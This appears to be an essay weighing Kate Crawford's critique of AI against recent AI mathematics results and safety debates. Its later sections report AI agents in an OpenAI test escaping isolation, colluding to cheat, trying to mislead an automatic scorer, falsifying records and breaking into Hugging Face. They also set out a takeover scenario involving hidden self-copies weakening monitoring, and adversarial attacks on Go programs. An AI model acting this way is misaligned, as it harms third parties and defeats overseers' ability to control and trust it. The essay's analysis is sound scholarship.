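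Crawford, Russell and Agüera y Arcas could agree about every move AlphaGo made and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, so to that extent their dispute is verbal. The same goes for autonomy, which Crawford also denies to AI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* includes an exchange on whether intelligence requires autonomy, a question that is hard to settle by observation. One side compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could count as intelligent even if it only ever answered questions. A critic replies that the argument doesn't address the actual worry, and would press a student who wrote it for much more detail.

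But Dreyfus made a factual claim when he objected that experts rely on unconscious know-how while computers need everything spelled out. Go supports the first half, because programmers who tried to write down what makes a good position never got close to professional play. AlphaGo refutes the second half, because its programmers spelled out only the rules and some features of the board, and its networks learned the know-how from examples.

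Agüera y Arcas and Crawford agree about where language models get their ability. Antikythera's chapter describes the models as "compressed distillations" of humanity's collective intelligence, which is close to Crawford's point that AI depends on other people's work. He concludes that the models are human intelligence, whereas she treats the dependence as a reason to think they are not intelligent at all.

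In an essay for Long Now, Agüera y Arcas complains about critics for whom a model cannot be intelligent "no matter what" it does. Crawford's definition does have this consequence. No program could refute her claim by winning a game or proving a theorem, but for the same reason, calling AI "not intelligent" in her sense doesn't help predict what a program will be able to do next year. Anyone who takes the slogan as reassurance about future capabilities is using a different definition of intelligence.

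### Questions whose askers don't know the answer

Pfungst had to arrange for Hans to be questioned by people who didn't know the answers. An open problem in mathematics meets this condition automatically. Nobody knows the answer, so the questioner can't leak it and it can't be in the training data.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Within days three of the proofs had been removed and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics. Nobody hits on a long proof by luck, as a horse can hit on a small number, so the model's overall rate of about 9% means more than the similar 8% that Hans managed when his questioners didn't know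 the answer. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the conjecture with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

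The certifiers had to rule out the possibility that the code had proved an easier statement that only looked like the hypothesis, something like a Clever Hans effect. So they put the real statement in a separate file that relies only on the standard library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

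The Riemann hypothesis is less clear evidence of what the model can do alone than OpenAI's results are. Torres (2026), in the news roundup *No. 035*, cites Quanta Magazine's observation that Alpöge guided Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. Alpöge didn't have the answer, but he could have given Claude good ideas. OpenAI's prompts might contain ideas too, and Leech and colleagues note that the company published them for only ten of its proofs. But written versions of the Riemann argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, so nobody can have guided Claude through it line by line. People are still working out why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

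AI systems have had other successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that the headline news in mid-2025 was that AI systems had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December 2026, djbinder was calling such systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. Some of the recent solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance. Even so, luck and cues from the questioner cannot plausibly explain a jump of this size.

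Cues from the data are harder to exclude, because the data often contained the methods, though not the answers. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who wrote in to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a favourite trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative", though the model's reliance on his work could also be taken as support for Crawford. He begins with the old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If Sauer's reuse of a trick in an unexpected place counts as intelligence, then the model's use of his trick is a poor reason not to call the model intelligent.

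### Go programs that lose to bad players

The prediction that statistical programs fail on unfamiliar material has come true in Go itself. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program for the sole purpose of beating KataGo, a freely available program that learns much as AlphaGo Zero did. Their adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. (One of the team was Stuart Russell, of the textbook.)

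In the best-known version of the attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring that KataGo has formed. A decent human player would see the danger in time, but KataGo doesn't react until the ring is lost. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the method and beat KataGo without computer help during the games. The attack also worked against other programs of the same family. Nobody could try it on AlphaGo, because DeepMind never released the program.

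Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, including the obvious one of training on such positions. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

So "statistical analysis at scale" was informative after all. KataGo had apparently learned a way of judging groups of stones that works almost everywhere but fails for rings, which seldom come up in ordinary play. Hans could do almost no arithmetic without his cue, whereas KataGo still plays better than any human when there are no rings. The attack shows a gap in KataGo's ability, and it would be strange to call that a lack of ability.

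Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks such holes are typical. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she argues that a person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones, but that this isn't true of AI. One of her examples is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this. In another case, a network that was very accurate at recognising malignant skin lesions was relying partly on rulers, which doctors had more often placed next to the malignant ones.

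Mitchell wants AI researchers to adopt the careful controls that psychologists use with babies and animals, as Pfungst did. She wrote before the autumn's mathematical results, and some of her objections don't apply to them. A model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist, and it can't get a proof past Lean by relying on an irrelevant cue, like the ruler in the picture. The models in the kiwi study are also old. But her main claim survives, because proving even a deep theorem is weak evidence of how well the same model will do at something quite different.

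### What a defender of Crawford can still say

Crawford gives a good reason for caution on page 213, where she writes that games "offer a closed world with defined parameters and clear victory conditions". Formal mathematics also has fixed rules, and a checker can test whether each attempt succeeds, so a model can try repeatedly and get clear feedback. Mitchell quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan making a similar point, that tasks that are easier to measure with a benchmark tend to be less like professional work. She adds that ten years after Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, there is a shortage of them.

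A defender can also borrow Bender's point that the things people call AI are separate systems, so Claude's success with prime numbers is not evidence about a program that matches faces for the police. Someone who defines intelligence as embodied and social can still say that no present system has it, as long as they don't also use the word to suggest that the systems can't do much.

Crawford's inference on page 215, that there is nothing to explain in a program because it runs on statistics, no longer works. She could drop it and lose little, because her questions about whom these systems serve and what they do to the planet are just as pressing if the systems are brilliant. On page 223, she describes software that cuts people off from unemployment benefits and accuses them of fraud. Lean can check a mathematical proof, but nothing comparable exists for benefit claims, and the people this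 software accuses are no safer because another program has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

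## A break-in by AI agents and the dispute over where the danger lies

Many safety researchers would say that a program able to prove the Riemann hypothesis may well make people less safe, because a system that capable could also do a lot of damage. Crawford answers this kind of worry on pages 213 to 215 of *Atlas of AI*, treating it as a form of enchanted determinism.

Her objection to enchanted determinism is mainly political. Even a system's engineers often can't explain how it reaches its results, and she thinks this makes it seem "too complex to regulate and too powerful to refuse" (page 214). Utopians offer computation as the solution to every problem, while dystopians blame algorithms for bad outcomes "as though they are independent agents" and, at the extreme, fear a superintelligence that will dominate or destroy humanity. Crawford calls these views "metaphysical twins" because both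 see power only in the technology and overlook the institutions it serves. She adds that people who fear domination by machines rarely mention the people the industry already dominates.

Both camps think AI is extremely powerful, but people can agree on that and still want opposite things done about it. Crawford's charge depends on whether the dystopians think nobody can do anything about it. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns of extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen wants AI to develop as fast as possible, and the Distributed AI Research Institute studies present harms, as Crawford does. The paper argues that all three camps present the future as more or less fixed. If that is right, some of Crawford's allies share the fatalism she criticizes in the other two camps.

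Its own findings are more mixed than that. MIRI asks governments to halt or strictly regulate AI development and wants them to have an "off switch", so it evidently doesn't think the technology is too powerful to refuse. Its complaint that the companies are not taking the problem seriously is also about institutions. One text per camp is a very small sample, but one counterexample shows that someone can fear superintelligence without being a determinist.

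### Competence without a mind

The argument from capability starts from the premise that the harm a system can do depends on its abilities and on what it pursues. Here, a system pursues a result if it keeps trying other ways of getting there when one fails. AlphaGo pursues a win in this sense, whether or not it wants one. Stuart Russell, the textbook author whose definition of intelligence Crawford criticises, writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters".

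The next premise is that a system can be competent even though it depends on mines and workers. A missile depends on both and is still dangerous. Dependence would protect people only if someone noticed the danger in time and was able and willing to cut off the supply.

So the slogan could be true, in whatever sense Crawford intends, and the risk could still be large. Showing that it is large requires evidence that AI systems are becoming able to do serious damage and that their developers can't reliably control what they pursue. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, has long warned of a serious risk that AI systems will take over. He worries partly that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, so they may learn to game the grading.

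Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, raises two objections to arguments of this type. He first objects that Russell treats human interests as universal and free of conflict. This is unfair to Russell, who spends much of a chapter on what a machine should do when people want different things. The second objection, directed at the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that software built to optimise a given goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. That may be right, but the argument still works if doing harm is a useful step towards an ordinary goal, such as a good mark on a test.

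A better objection is that the first premise is incomplete, because harm also depends on what people connect a system to, who is watching it and whether they have a reason to stop it. Even a brilliant program can't break into anything from a computer with no network connection. Connections, oversight and incentives are matters of institutions and money, so Crawford's questions belong in the argument even on the safety researchers' own terms.

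### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other computers. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a secret code. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs could not be attacked in this way.

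Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had a method for working out the secret code in any task.

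The agents then spent most of their effort hiding their cheating. They expected an automatic scorer to read their records and fail any that had cheated, so they looked for ways to mislead it. About 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, the scorer did not check for cheating.

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

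### Who answers for it

Crawford's first question on page 215 is "Whom do these systems serve?" OpenAI built the models, designed the experiment and stood to gain from knowing what its models could do. Its OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report explains that the company had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. This is close to extraction in Crawford's sense, since OpenAI got the measurements while Hugging Face bore much of the burden and the agents used other organisations' login details.

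According to OpenAI's report, agents were already communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they compromised an internal system and caused an outage. Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and then withheld the details (Smalley,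 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

In his suit, Bonta treats the break-in as the conduct of a company, as Crawford would want. But his case also relies on what the models are like. He accuses OpenAI of developing models that cheat, conceal their misbehaviour and attack third parties. If the models could do none of this, OpenAI would have had little to foresee.

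Answering only Crawford's questions would explain why a company in a hurry might test its models without enough protection, but not why hundreds of agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. The answers would be almost the same if an employee had misconfigured a server and an ordinary program had damaged Hugging Face by accident. A public university that ran the same models with the same safeguards off would presumably have had the same trouble, even though it has no shareholders.

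One can also describe the agents as acting on their own without excusing OpenAI. A horse's owner is responsible when it bites someone, even though nobody told it to bite. Crawford is right that companies could use talk of rogue machines to avoid blame, but the remedy is to hold them liable, which doesn't require denying that the machines did something unexpected.

Crawford's later writing on agents concerns a different danger. In *AI Agents Will Be Manipulation Engines*, a December 2024 essay for WIRED, she predicted that personal agents would charm people into trusting them and then quietly steer what they buy, read and do, in the interests of the companies behind them. Such agents are dangerous because they serve their makers too well, whereas the agents in July did something their maker didn't want. A company could easily have both problems, and solving one would do little to solve the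 other.

### What the agents were after, and whether it will recur

Safety researchers ask what the agents could do, what they were pursuing and whether something similar will happen again. The answer to the first question is fairly clear. Working together, the agents broke into a technology company's systems and reached milestones that the investigators think no single agent of similar ability would have reached.

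*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the agents were doing something like collective research on how to cheat. Cotra had assumed that they wanted to steal answers. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing so that the others could learn from the result. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active at its height joined in quickly. At least one refused, and called the activity malicious in a passage quoted beneath the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

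The agents could have done all this without wanting anything in the way people do. One reader of Cotra's post suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because the systems were simply trying very hard to complete the task. This less dramatic explanation is probably a good one, but it makes the break-in no less serious for Hugging Face, and it describes almost exactly what Russell was worried about.

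The records support a less alarming reading in one respect. Summarizing the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, but the ones the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests meant to deceive the scorer.

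However, the investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. They didn't catch the model lying, but they say they can't rule it out. OpenAI also provided about $400,000 worth of computing for free. Crawford would surely notice that an independent inquiry into an AI company needed the company's own model and chips.

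Millar (2026) reports in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that in September OpenAI disclosed further breaches by its models, and Google disclosed that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. So the problem isn't limited to one laboratory or one badly designed test, although impossible tasks clearly made it worse.

Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. Those copies could get newer models to cooperate with them and weaken the company's monitoring. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI, and governments and armies would come to depend on the results.

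"More than half of the way" is a personal judgement, since no scale exists for the distance to a takeover. The agents in July also made little effort to hide from people, so the step from their behaviour to patient, long-term deception is conjecture. But the takeover story relies at nearly every stage on people delegating too much, failing to check and continuing to pay for the chips, so it does not fit Crawford's description of dystopians. Cotra also worries that AI companies will cover up such problems, a concern consistent with Crawford's views.

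The safety reading also has a gap, partly because of OpenAI. The investigators' agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour but not how well the safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned remedies were any good. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. As a result, the report describes in great detail what the agents wrote to one another but contains very little about who at OpenAI decided what. Another of Cotra's readers asked why the company hadn't just run the tests on machines with no internet connection.

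Safety researchers are aware of this. METR has called for outside investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and to judge whether a developer's countermeasures would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on LessWrong wanted the law to force companies to admit investigators with the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

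### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Crawford's passage on the twins implies that fear of future machines draws attention away from people whom AI harms now. O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema in December 2025, makes the charge at length. He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as humanity's indispensable guardians, and that this helps them to raise money and avoid scrutiny. Meanwhile Amazon's warehouse workers take orders from an algorithm, and content moderators watch violent material for low pay. Science writer Philip Ball likewise describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed, in Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*|

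.

The industry explanation fits some warnings better than others. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". People don't usually resign from a company to promote it. Franzen isn't persuaded by the warnings either, but for a different reason. He worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

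Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the charge in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still worried them more.

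This is good evidence that the public can worry about two things at once. But the experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, and O'Sullivan is mostly concerned with money and political influence. Legislators' time and foundations' budgets are limited, so spending them on one concern leaves less for another. Nobody can tell from a survey whether a grant for research on superintelligence would otherwise have gone to research on warehouse work, or whether a company's lobbyists used talk of extinction to fend off a labour law.

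O'Sullivan doesn't show this either. He points to money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and to government bodies that study extreme risks. This evidence shows that the concern has powerful backers, but not that present harms would have received more attention without it. One of his main examples is an American executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared.

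The critics' position has shifted a little since the break-in. In October 2025, *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) described an "unshakable belief in imagined threats" at a conference on advanced AI. A year later, critics at the AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded, were arguing about who was to blame for real threats. According to the institute's *Press* page, Boyan Milanov told the New York Times that AI companies were responsible for failing to follow standard security practice. In WIRED in November 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommended established methods of risk assessment. Engineers use these methods for systems that have no mind, so Khlaaf and Russell may disagree less about method than about how bad the worst case is.

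### Counting the chips

O'Sullivan wants developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before they release it, and he wants international agreements to limit the most dangerous research. Many of the people he criticises want the same. Such limits would be very hard to enforce if AI were as immaterial as the word "cloud" suggests, and Crawford's material framing is most useful to safety researchers on this question of enforcement.

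On pages 215 and 216 she describes the plans for a Google data centre in The Dalles, Oregon. It has three buildings of 68,680 square feet each, with gas mains, sewer pipes and high-voltage lines, and a 2008 estimate was that it would use as much energy as 82,000 homes. She wants readers to see how much the company depends on public utilities, but an inspector could also use the plans to find the computers.

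Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, is easier to govern than data or algorithms. This is because large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips and withhold them, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Governments could therefore use compute to find out who is training large models, direct chips towards beneficial work or enforce a limit.

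Some laws already set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 sets its threshold at 10^26. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so finishing in 100 days would take roughly 29,000 such chips. Buying and running that many chips leaves records, including invoices and a large electricity bill. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, with varying strictness.

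O'Sullivan objects that treating compute as a strategic resource makes it seem normal for a few data centre owners to hold so much power. Sastry and colleagues share some of this concern and warn that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power further. Compute thresholds also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations.

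Counting chips would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was entitled to its chips and had assigned them to the test, so a meter on the building would have shown nothing unusual. To prevent the break-in, someone would also have had to read the agents' messages to one another.
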